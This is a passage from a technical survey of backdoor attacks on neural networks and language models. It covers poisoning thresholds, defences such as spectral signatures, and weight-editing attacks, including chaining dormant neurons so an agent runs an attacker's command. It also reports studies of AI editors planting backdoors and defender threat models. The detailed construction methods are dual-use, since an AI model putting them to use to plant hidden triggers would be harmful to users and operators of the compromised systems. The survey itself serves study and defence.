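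Clean accuracy barely moves in this model for a second reason. A small amount of poison shifts the boundary between the classes, so one class loses almost exactly the accuracy that the other gains, and the net change is proportional to $\pi^2$. The attack success rate has a ceiling below 100% in both regimes, because the clean data limits how far training can move the weights. For classes that an honest classifier separates with 93.3% accuracy, the ceiling is about 98.5% when $\pi$ is small.

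These results come from a heavily simplified setting with one neuron, two classes, Gaussian noise and effectively unlimited data. Seddik and Seddik also fix $u$ at the direction that best detects the trigger. When they let training choose the direction in one test case, its overlap with the trigger was 64% to 95% of the maximum.

They tested the model on 3s against 8s from MNIST, pullovers against coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships against birds from CIFAR-10. The measured exponents were close to $-1/4$ and $-1/2$ on all three. However, they fitted Gaussian clouds to the images and trained on points drawn from the clouds, so these experiments did not test the Gaussian assumption. Poison fractions ran from 1% to 36%, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. In a separate comparison, an ordinary neural network also needed a weaker trigger when it learned its features, which supports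 the direction of the effect but not the exact exponents.

### A nearly constant number of documents

Seddik and Seddik offer their analysis as an explanation of a result about large language models. These models first learn from an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs to poison a nearly constant number of samples as models grow, rather than a fixed percentage of the text.

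They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. An attack succeeded if perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose sharply when the trigger was present.

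The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed.

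The theory of Seddik and Seddik explains only part of this. It is based on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, so a 20-fold dilution would still require a trigger about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean when the trigger is a phrase.

Two studies of fine-tuning also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data, but neither found a threshold near 250. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted a hidden call to an outside tool, none of the 161 training runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

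The kind of clean data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones can strengthen a planted persona when the clean examples are of the same kind as the poisoned ones. With general instruction data, the persona almost never appeared.

The most important qualification comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues had not tested this. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when it met the trigger, which is a harder behaviour than the one Souly and colleagues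 studied.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in single runs. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, about half a million documents, the rate reached 93% for the largest model when the trigger was a kind of file path found naturally on the target's machines. For this 93% figure, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Single attempts succeeded 51% of the time. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 32-attempt rate was only 10.5%.

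These results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, because both the behaviour and the later training were different. The experiments don't show which difference made 250 documents too few. The results do mean that 250 is a poor estimate of how many documents an attacker would need to backdoor a finished product.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success at the 0.1% rate rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as the models grew. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the reverse for a different kind of poison, which makes a model favour one name over another without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15%.

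### What a poisoner cannot control

The attacker's influence ends when training starts, and the result then depends partly on chance. Hu and colleagues trained each main configuration three times with different random choices. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the same amount of poison gave success rates from 24% to 84%. In *SilentCall*, runs near the threshold succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, and the training loss did not indicate which had happened.

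An attacker who adds more poison to be safe risks exposing the backdoor. According to *SilentCall*, the clean examples teach the model to wait for the trigger. If poisoned examples outnumber them, the behaviour starts to appear without the trigger, and a defender can detect it without knowing the trigger. Clean training can also weaken a backdoor, as Liao and colleagues had noted. Souly and colleagues saw this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Its attack success rate slowly fell during clean training.

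### Traces in the training set

Poisoned examples stay in the training set, where a defender can look for them. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed early on that poisoned examples leave a statistical trace even when they are hard to spot by eye.

The attacker has the training data and knows the architecture and the training algorithm, but doesn't train the model. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, 5% of the target class, were enough to make the model classify about 90% of triggered images as that class. Clean accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, the same as without poison.

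The trace comes from the way the network learns. A trigger predicts the label very well, so training amplifies the network's internal response to it. Poisoned images may look ordinary as pixels, but in the later layers they move away from the clean images with the same label. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and, for each class, records the activity $R(x_i)$ of one late layer for every image. They subtract the class average $\hat R$, find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most, and score each image by how far it lies along that direction:

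$$\tau_i=\left(\left(R(x_i)-\hat R\right)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. In many experiments this removed all the poisoned images, and the share of triggered images classified as the target class fell to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same procedure failed on raw pixels.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within the clean and the poisoned group, and $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the two groups, then it is enough that

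$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The averages must lie about 11$\sigma$ apart at $\varepsilon=5\%$ and about 35$\sigma$ apart at 0.5%, so the guarantee's condition is harder to meet when the attacker uses less poison. The defender also has to guess an upper limit for $\varepsilon$, because the method removes 1.5 times that fraction of the images from every class, including classes with no poison.

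Tran and colleagues tested their defence on relabelled images with visible marks, and it does worse against subtler poison. When Souri and colleagues used it against their clean-label attack, the attack success rate fell from 85% to 37%, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Two other defences cut the success rate to 13% and 15%, but clean accuracy dropped to about 70%. An attacker who knows the clean data can also place poison where filters won't remove it, as Koh and colleagues showed for attacks meant to lower accuracy.

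Text can be even harder to filter. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the most effective documents were ordinary-looking technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. They contained no imitation conversations that a filter could search for, and no odd strings either when the trigger was a plausible file path.

Some newer defences try to stop the network from learning the backdoor, so they don't have to find every poisoned example. One adds a short extra path to a classifier, trains the network so that the trigger's influence collects in that path, and then deletes it. Across ten standard attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success rates to around 1% or less. Average clean accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% with no defence. The method needs no clean data, but the defender has to control the training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished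 network.

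## Planting a backdoor by editing the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor by directly changing some of the weights in an already trained network, so a defender has no poisoned training set to filter. The attacker also depends less on luck than someone who poisons data, because they can change a weight, run the network, and undo the change if it did any harm.

Most of these attacks rely on spare neurons, which matter little to a trained network's normal behaviour. A network usually contains some, and an attacker can change their weights with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. With the right new weights, a spare neuron responds to the trigger and raises the score of the target class.

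### A neuron that detects the patch

Suppose the white patch in the digit classifier is three pixels wide and three pixels high, and that brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The attacker picks a neuron in the first layer that the network hardly uses. They set its weight to 1 for each of the nine patch pixels and to 0 for the other 775, and they set its bias to −8.5. The function $\phi$ here is ReLU, a common choice that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The neuron's output is then

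$$a=\max\left(0,\;x_1+x_2+\dots+x_9-8.5\right)$$

When all nine pixels are white, the output is 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. When any of them is black, the sum is at most 8 and the output is 0.

The attacker still has to connect the neuron to the classifier's output. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. For simplicity, we assume the neuron feeds directly into the ten scores, and we ignore the patch's effect on the other neurons. The attacker gives the connection to the score for 7 a weight of 40 and sets the neuron's other outgoing weights to 0.

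| Picture | Neuron's output | Score for 3 | Score for 7 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 3 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 with eight of the nine pixels white and one black | 0 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 with the whole patch | 0.5 | 12 | 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 22 | 7 |

Any outgoing weight above 20 would have changed this answer, because half the weight has to exceed the gap of 10 between the two scores. An attacker who has the inference set can measure this gap for every picture and choose a weight just large enough to overcome the largest gap. Without those pictures, the attacker has to guess the weight, and an unnecessarily large one is easier for a defender to notice. In a deeper network, the attacker also needs at least one neuron in each later layer to carry the signal.

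The neuron responds to nine white pixels in the corner whether or not the attacker put them there, so the network will also call an ordinary picture with a white corner a 7. This doesn't happen on MNIST, where the corner is always dark, but it would happen on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Some of those pictures have a white corner, so Hong and colleagues used a blue square as the trigger there.

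The toy neuron computes a logical "and" of nine conditions. Hong and colleagues also built "or" and "not" from single neurons, so in principle an attacker can combine neurons to detect triggers much more complicated than a patch.

### Backdoors without poisoning

Hong and colleagues distinguished planting a backdoor from poisoning data, which is only one way to change a network's weights. They searched ordinary trained networks for spare capacity by silencing neurons one at a time and measuring the effect on accuracy, using about 100 pictures. In a convolutional network, whose early layers consist of small filters, they could manipulate about 90% of the individual filters with an accuracy loss below 5%. Some of the spare neurons already responded slightly differently when the trigger was present. Hong and colleagues amplified that difference from layer to layer and then connected the neurons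 to the target class.

They tested the attack on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and PubFigs, a set of photographs of public figures. The attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. On MNIST, the edit reduced one network's clean accuracy from 97% to 94% or 95%, with an attack success rate of 100%.

The 96% figure excludes some combinations of network and trigger, either because the trigger didn't suit the network or because both weight editing and poisoning failed. The attacker also had a narrower choice of triggers than in the toy example. The face recognition network had learned to ignore the corners of photographs, since faces don't appear there, so the researchers used a watermark instead of a corner patch. On CIFAR-10 and on faces, they also adjusted the trigger's pattern to suit the network.

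The attack did not need the training data. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 pictures similar to the network's normal inputs, which an attacker could collect from public sources. With 50 pictures, they achieved a 100% success rate on two CIFAR-10 networks, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 training pictures to do about as well.

They then tried the defences of the time for finished networks, including fine-tuning on clean pictures and pruning, which removes the filters that are least active on clean pictures. They pruned until accuracy had fallen by 5%. The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterwards.

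| Defence | Edited networks | Poisoned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all datasets tested | 88% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| Pruning, SVHN | 89% to 96% | 69% to 80% |
| Pruning, CIFAR-10 | 81% to 90% | 93% to 98% |

Neither fine-tuning nor pruning removed the backdoor. The edited networks mostly withstood fine-tuning slightly better than the poisoned ones, but on CIFAR-10 pruning weakened them more. Adding random noise to the weights or limiting their size left the attack at least 98% effective.

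Hong and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, which detects backdoored models by searching for a small pattern that sends almost every input to one class. It assumes that the trigger is small and nearly always works. When the attack broke these assumptions, Neural Cleanse flagged the MNIST networks at most 10% of the time, though the trigger still worked on more than 90% of pictures.

The attackers in these tests knew the defences and adapted to them, while the defenders used methods designed for poisoned networks. The results are therefore good evidence that those methods don't work on edited weights, but weaker evidence about defences designed to counter weight editing. Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every backdoor of this kind, but that for any particular backdoored network there is a defence that would detect it.

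### How little the attacker needs to know

Gu and colleagues had suggested thinking of a backdoored network as two networks side by side. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues built almost that without changing the architecture. They trained a tiny separate network that gives a large output when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise. They used its weights to replace those of an equally narrow path through the target network, disconnected that path from its neighbours, and connected its output to the target class. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, the path took up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity.

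In this attack, called subnet replacement, the attacker needs to know the architecture and have a few unlabelled pictures, but doesn't need to read the existing weights. The same tiny network works in any copy of the architecture. Qi and colleagues reported median success rates above 99% for every architecture they tested. They also trained a version to recognise a physical trigger. It worked with the trigger beside everyday objects, at various distances and angles, and in one case with the trigger viewed through a beer glass.

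The effect on clean accuracy depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, the median loss was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16 but 9.37 points for MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones. On ImageNet, the losses were 1.28 and 13.56 points. An attacker who chooses a path without looking at the weights may overwrite something important, and a compact network has less spare capacity. Hong and colleagues instead inspected the network to avoid important neurons. Seeing the weights therefore seems most useful to an attacker when the network is small.

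Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, made the opposite trade. Their attacker can read the weights but has no data at all. The attack, DFBA, changes one neuron in each layer before the output layer. The neuron in the first layer works as a switch, and its output is

$$s(x)=\max\left(0,\;\lambda-\sum_{n}\left|w_n(x_n-\delta_n)\right|\right)$$

The sum runs over the pixels under the trigger. At pixel $n$, the trigger's value is $\delta_n$, the picture's value is $x_n$, and the neuron's weight is $w_n$. A perfect copy of the trigger gives an output of $\lambda$, and any difference from the trigger lowers the output. The toy neuron is the case where every $w_n$ and $\delta_n$ equals 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Cao and colleagues found that a $\lambda$ of 0.1 was small enough to keep ordinary pictures from activating the switch. Neurons in the later layers amplify the signal until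 it determines the answer.

Attacking without data limits the attacker's control over the trigger. They can choose where it goes, but the switch neuron's existing weights determine its pattern. Each trigger pixel takes its highest possible value if the neuron's weight for that pixel is positive, and its lowest otherwise.

DFBA had a 100% success rate on all ten combinations of network and dataset that Cao and colleagues tried, including two large networks for ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points, and fell most on ImageNet. The edit took less than a second. In a direct comparison on MNIST, the attack of Hong and colleagues succeeded 94.6% of the time, even with 10,000 training pictures, and lowered accuracy slightly more than DFBA did.

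Cao and colleagues also proved that, on inputs that don't activate the switch, the edited network gives exactly the same outputs as the original network with the chosen neurons removed. The edit therefore reduces accuracy on these inputs only as much as removing those few neurons would. If none of a defender's test inputs activates the switch, a detector that uses only the network's outputs or gradients on those inputs will produce the same result as it would for the network with the neurons removed. Fine-tuning on such inputs also won't change the neurons that carry the backdoor.

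The guarantee doesn't cover a defender who reads the weights. In a fully connected network, for instance, a first-layer neuron whose weights are zero outside one small patch of the input might well look odd. The guarantee also depends on how ordinary inputs behave, which the full-knowledge attacker can check but an attacker without data can't.

The fourth attack on images uses no artificial trigger. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) changed a face recognition network so that it failed only on people they had chosen in advance. Their method, Weight Surgery, alters only the last layer.

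Many face recognition systems compare two photographs instead of picking a name from a fixed list. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which represents an arrow in a space with many dimensions (512 in the system that Zehavi and colleagues attacked). Photographs of the same person give arrows that point in similar directions. The system reports a match when the angle between the two arrows is small enough.

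To hide someone, the attacker averages the arrows from that person's photographs to find their typical direction $v$. They then change the last layer so that it removes the part of every arrow that lies along $v$. If two arrows are both at an angle $\theta$ to $v$, and $\alpha$ is the angle between them before the edit and $\alpha'$ the angle after it, then

$$1-\cos\alpha'=\frac{1-\cos\alpha}{\sin^2\theta}$$

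Suppose two photographs of the target give arrows that are each 30° from $v$ and 41° from each other. Then $\sin^2\theta$ is 0.25 and $1-\cos\alpha$ is about 0.25, so $1-\cos\alpha'$ is about 1 and the new angle is about 90°. The system no longer detects any resemblance between the two photographs. The arrows for photographs of another person are almost at right angles to $v$, so $\sin^2\theta$ is almost 1 and the angle between them barely changes.

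To make the system confuse two people, the attacker instead removes the direction in which their typical arrows differ.

When Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities one at a time, the system failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97.0% to 98.3% of the time. When they merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, it matched a photograph of one to a photograph of the other 98.5% of the time. Hiding all ten celebrities in one network lowered the success rate for each by at most about one percentage point. In most of the experiments, accuracy for everyone else fell by less than 0.05%.

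The person's own face is the trigger, so the backdoor works on natural photographs and nobody has to wear or carry anything. The attacker needs photographs of the targeted people but not of anyone else. Removing a direction leaves a trace in the last layer, whose weight matrix has a lower rank than training would normally produce. Zehavi and colleagues point out that a defender could check for this, but they also describe a version of the attack that doesn't leave the trace.

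| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the ability to change weights | What changes | Loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Architecture, weights, 50 to 250 ordinary pictures | Selected neurons and filters | Up to about 3 points |
| Qi and colleagues | Architecture, a few unlabelled pictures | One narrow path through the network | 0.2 to 13.6 points (medians) |
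| Cao and colleagues | Architecture, weights | One neuron in each layer before the output | Less than 3 points |
| Zehavi and colleagues | Architecture, weights, photographs of the targeted people | The last layer | Mostly less than 0.05 points |

None of these attackers needs the training set, so keeping it secret does little to stop someone who can change the weights. The full-knowledge attacker can use their extra information to make the backdoor harder to notice. They can find the neurons that matter least and make sure that no expected input triggers the backdoor.

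### A backdoor as a false fact

Language models are much larger than these image classifiers, and they output sentences instead of choosing among ten classes. The first attacks to plant backdoors in them by editing weights borrowed a technique for correcting facts. Researchers had found that they could treat a language model's feed-forward layers as a memory that stores values under keys. The key might be the model's internal representation of "the CEO of Apple", and the value the information that leads it to answer "Tim Cook". A small change to a layer's weights can replace that value and leave most others unchanged.

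Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, used this technique to store a malicious answer under the trigger. Let $W$ be the weights of one such layer. The columns of $K$ and $V$ are keys and values that the model already holds, and those of $K_b$ and $V_b$ are the keys for text with the trigger and the values that produce the attacker's answer. The ideal change $\Delta$ to the weights would minimise

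$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K-V\rVert+\lVert (W+\Delta)K_b-V_b\rVert$$

The first term preserves the existing memories, and the second installs the backdoor. Li and colleagues calculated an approximate solution in small batches.

A fact can have a single key, but a trigger has to work in any sentence, and the model represents it differently depending on the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore took keys from 15 example texts, each with the trigger inserted at a random place. An attacker doesn't need the victim's data for this, because 15 texts of the right kind are easy to collect or to write with another language model.

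They tested the method on two older models, GPT-2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news articles by subject, answering a question about someone's mother tongue, and giving an opinion on a topic. With no worked examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded more than 99.8% of the time on the first three tasks and about 96% of the time on opinions. Performance on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

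Poisoning GPT-2-XL with the same 15 texts succeeded 74% of the time on film reviews and badly damaged its ability to answer unrelated questions. With more than 67,000 training examples, poisoning worked as well as the edit but still damaged performance on unrelated tasks. The edit's main advantage was therefore that it preserved this performance.

The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on the full clean dataset. It still worked at least 99.9% of the time on the two classification tasks in GPT-2-XL, and 85% to 89% of the time in GPT-J.

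Later results suggest that the method doesn't work on every model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated the attack on newer open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found it less effective. On news articles, it succeeded 40% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and never on a 1-billion-parameter one. The edited 3-billion-parameter model also sorted only 32% of ordinary articles correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subjects, so an attacker would struggle to pass it off as a working news classifier.

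The same survey notes that the evidence for BadEdit comes mainly from classification, editing facts and controlling the sentiment of a reply. Whether BadEdit works for more complicated outputs is still an open question.

### Reprogramming dormant neurons in AI agents

Controlling a complicated output matters most to an attacker when the language model is an agent that operates a computer, because a command usually has to be exactly right to run. Other researchers have extended edits like BadEdit to longer outputs, but Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lazare, veni foras* that the attacker loses exact control over the wording as the output gets longer. Their attack, Lazarus, applies the principle of the toy neuron, using a separate neuron for each token of the command.

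The attacker looks for dormant neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer, which has more than 12,000 neurons even in a model with 8 billion parameters. A neuron counts as dormant if silencing it hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. The attacker rewrites the first dormant neuron to respond to the trigger and make the command's first token more likely. The second neuron responds when the trigger is present and the model has just produced the first token, and it makes the second token more likely. The chain continues until the model has written the whole command.

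Neurons in these models are slightly more complicated than the toy neuron. Each has two sets of incoming weights, $w^g$ and $w^u$, and for an internal state $h$ its output is

$$a(h)=\text{silu}(w^g\cdot h)\,(w^u\cdot h),\qquad \text{silu}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function silu is a smooth relative of ReLU. Zeng and colleagues set both groups of weights to the same values, chosen so that $z=w^g\cdot h$ is positive when the neuron should respond and negative otherwise. The output is almost 100 when $z$ is 10 and about 0.005 when $z$ is −10. The toy neuron outputs exactly 0 on ordinary pictures, but this one always produces a small output even when it should not respond, and large outgoing weights amplify it. An optional second stage reduces this unwanted output by training the edited weights for a few hundred steps.

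Zeng and colleagues also proved conditions under which $P$ edited neurons are enough to produce a command of $P$ tokens. The internal states at which a neuron should respond have to be separable from all the others by a flat boundary. If silencing the chosen neurons changes the model's predictions by an average of $\kappa$, as measured by the KL divergence, then on the ordinary text that the proof covers, the edited model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's by an average of at most

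$$\sqrt{\kappa/2}+\varepsilon$$

where the attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like. In two of the models, the researchers could silence 128 neurons at once and keep $\kappa$ below 0.001. That makes the first term about 0.02, so on average the probability of any particular next token would change by no more than about two percentage points. An attack needs far fewer than 128 neurons.

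| Model | Edited neurons | Example sessions used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The model never produced the command in the trigger-free sessions the researchers checked. They measured success by testing whether the model's predictions on recordings of agents at work contained the complete command.

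The abstract describes Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, as equally vulnerable, but the table shows that Qwen was harder to attack. More data helped the attack a great deal on Qwen but hardly at all on the smaller model. The command's format also matters, because different agent programs expect different ones. When Zeng and colleagues tested one edited model with a format they hadn't used to prepare the attack, it produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

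The edit also leaves traces. An AI agent built a detector that flagged 91.4% of the edited models without a clean copy for comparison. It also flagged 9.7% of the clean models, so a website that hosts models would have to investigate about one clean model in ten.

### Language models as weight editors

According to Zeng and colleagues, the idea of chaining dormant neurons came from Claude Code, a programming agent running Anthropic's model Opus 4.5. The agent found it autonomously in February 2026, and the researchers then spent months turning it into a systematic method.

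In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked whether general-purpose language models could plant a backdoor by themselves, without such a method. They gave a language model, which they call the editor, a trained network's weights and plain-English instructions describing the backdoor they wanted. The editor could read and change the weights, but it had no examples from the task and could neither run the network nor calculate its gradients. For the two image classifiers, it could consult public reference material. The researchers gave the editor no feedback and tested the edited network only after the editor had finished.

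The three targets were a small fully connected network that classified MNIST digits, a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, which sorted news articles into four subjects. The trigger was a white patch in the bottom right corner for the two image classifiers and the word "flag" at the end of an article for Qwen. Before the edits, the networks' clean accuracies were 95.0%, 92.0% and 94.8%, respectively.

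All five editors reached a 100% attack success rate on the digit classifier with no measurable loss of accuracy. The table shows how many parameters each one changed in that classifier and how it performed on the other two targets.

| Editor | Digits: parameters changed | Photographs: success / clean accuracy | News: success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% / 90.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
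| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% / 83.5% | 0.9% / 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% / 85.8% | 0.9% / 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% / 69.5% | 3.5% / 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.3% / 91.6% | 1.0% / 94.8% |

Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. It changed six of the digit classifier's roughly 235,000 parameters, fewer than the nine pixels in the trigger. This is possible because the corner is dark in every ordinary MNIST picture, so a network can detect the patch from only some of its pixels. In the Qwen model, GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 parameters, or 0.02% of the total. It also achieved 100% on two other versions of Qwen, one of which had not been trained on news articles.

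Of the four successful editors on the photographs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest parameters but did the most damage. Its network labelled 24% of ordinary pictures of other things as aeroplanes, the target class, and any user who tested it would have noticed. GPT-6 Astra's edit lowered accuracy on the same task by 1.4 percentage points, about as much as poisoning did, and its trigger worked 100% of the time, compared with 94.6% for poisoning.

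Wang and colleagues tested small networks on simple tasks. All three targets were classifiers in practice, because Qwen had to choose among four labels instead of writing freely. They tried one trigger for each target. They lack complete records of the editing attempts, so their results show what an editor can do but not how often a request would succeed.

It also isn't clear how the edits to Qwen work. GPT-5.6 Sol's record of one of its edits suggests that the edit relied on the trigger being at a predictable place near the end of the text. Such a backdoor might fail if the trigger word came earlier, but the researchers didn't confirm that the edit worked this way.

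Wang and colleagues cite Lazarus as concurrent work and note that it relies on a specialised procedure and on observing the target model as it runs. Lazarus also attacked much larger models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and made them write complete commands. Four of the five editors failed even on a half-billion-parameter model that chose among four answers. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded, but nobody has yet tested whether it could plant a Lazarus-style backdoor in a large agent without data or the ability to run the model.

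## Why defenders treat this attacker as the strongest case

Koh and colleagues accepted that a real attacker might know less than the one in their poisoning experiments, but they wanted defences that would work even against that better-informed attacker. Defenders apply the same reasoning to backdoors when they assume a full-knowledge attacker, who can also change the model's weights.

### An attacker can ignore what they know

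An attacker who knows the training set can act as if they didn't, and an attacker with permission to overwrite the weights can leave them alone. Every attack open to a weaker attacker is therefore also open to the full-knowledge attacker. Let $A_{\text{weak}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ be the sets of attacks that the two can carry out, and let $R(d,a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $d$. Because $A_{\text{weak}}$ lies inside $A_{\text{full}}$,

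$$\max_{a\in A_{\text{weak}}} R(d,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A_{\text{full}}} R(d,a)$$

If a defender can prove that no full-knowledge attack succeeds more than 5% of the time, the same limit applies to a stranger who can only upload pictures to a website. But if some full-knowledge attack succeeds 95% of the time, the defender learns almost nothing about the stranger, whose best attack might succeed just as often or never.

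The comparison is valid only if the defender has the same resources against both attackers. Abad and colleagues, for example, assume in all their threat models that the defender has a trusted set of clean examples. If the stronger attacker could also tamper with those examples, results that depend on them would no longer apply.

The inequality is also about the best attack of each kind, while an experiment tests particular attacks. For example, pruning weakened the backdoors that Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edited into CIFAR-10 networks more than it weakened backdoors planted by poisoning. A defender who tested pruning only against those edits would have overestimated how well it works against poisoning. So a defence that stops one full-knowledge attack may still fail against a weaker attacker who uses a different method.

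### Kerckhoffs's principle and security by design

Defenders assumed a well-informed enemy long before computers existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble" (translated in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025). The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "The enemy knows the system being used."

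Kerckhoffs's principle allows some details of a system to stay secret. Hall and colleagues agree that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this because the system has no protection left once the secret gets out. A cipher also keeps one secret, its key, which the user can replace if the enemy learns it. For someone defending a neural network, the closest equivalent to a key is a random choice made after the attacker has acted, such as the starting weights for a new round of training.

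Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, go further and argue that secrecy can make a system less secure. In their model, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while bad hackers exploit it and usually gain more. Only closed systems cost anything to examine, which deters the hackers with the least to gain, who are mostly the good ones. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

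The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. It also considers only flaws that were already there, not flaws someone plants on purpose. It therefore supports letting outsiders examine networks, but it doesn't settle what a backdoor attacker can do.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli applied similar thinking to machine learning, under the name "security by design", in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014). Designers of spam filters and malware detectors often wait for an attack, study it and retrain the classifier, and the attacker then finds a way round the new version. Biggio and colleagues recommend simulating likely attacks before the system goes into use, with explicit assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They expect that attackers will then need more time and skill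 to find a weakness.

They also ask for realistic and minimal assumptions about what a defender can keep secret. This is less demanding than assuming that the attacker knows everything. For instance, a company may have good reason to think that nobody outside it can predict its customers' future inputs.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to assume that the attacker can read the weights, but assuming that the attacker can also change them needs a separate justification, based on who could get that access. An enemy who steals a cipher machine learns how it works but gains no way to rewire the machines the army still uses.

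### When weight editing covers poisoning

Some defenders receive only a finished network. Guo and colleagues describe this as the position of a user whose training company turns out to be the attacker. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes the defender has even less access and can only submit inputs and read the output probabilities, because model owners often keep the training data and weights private.

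For a defender with only the finished network, an attacker who can edit the weights can do anything that a poisoner can. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all possible weights for a given architecture. Let $\text{Train}(D\cup P,\,r)$ be the weights that result from training on clean data $D$ and poisoned examples $P$ with random choices $r$. Whatever the poison and the random choices,

$$\text{Train}(D\cup P,\,r)\in\Theta$$

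The attacker can privately train a copy of the network on poisoned data and replace the victim's weights with the copy's. The defender then receives the same weights as if the victim had trained on the poisoned data, so no test of the network could distinguish the two cases. A full-knowledge attacker has the data needed for this, although the training could be too expensive for a large language model.

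An attacker who can only poison the training data can't reliably produce every model that an attacker who edits the weights can, because some weights are very unlikely to come out of training, such as the low-rank last layer left by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir's edit.

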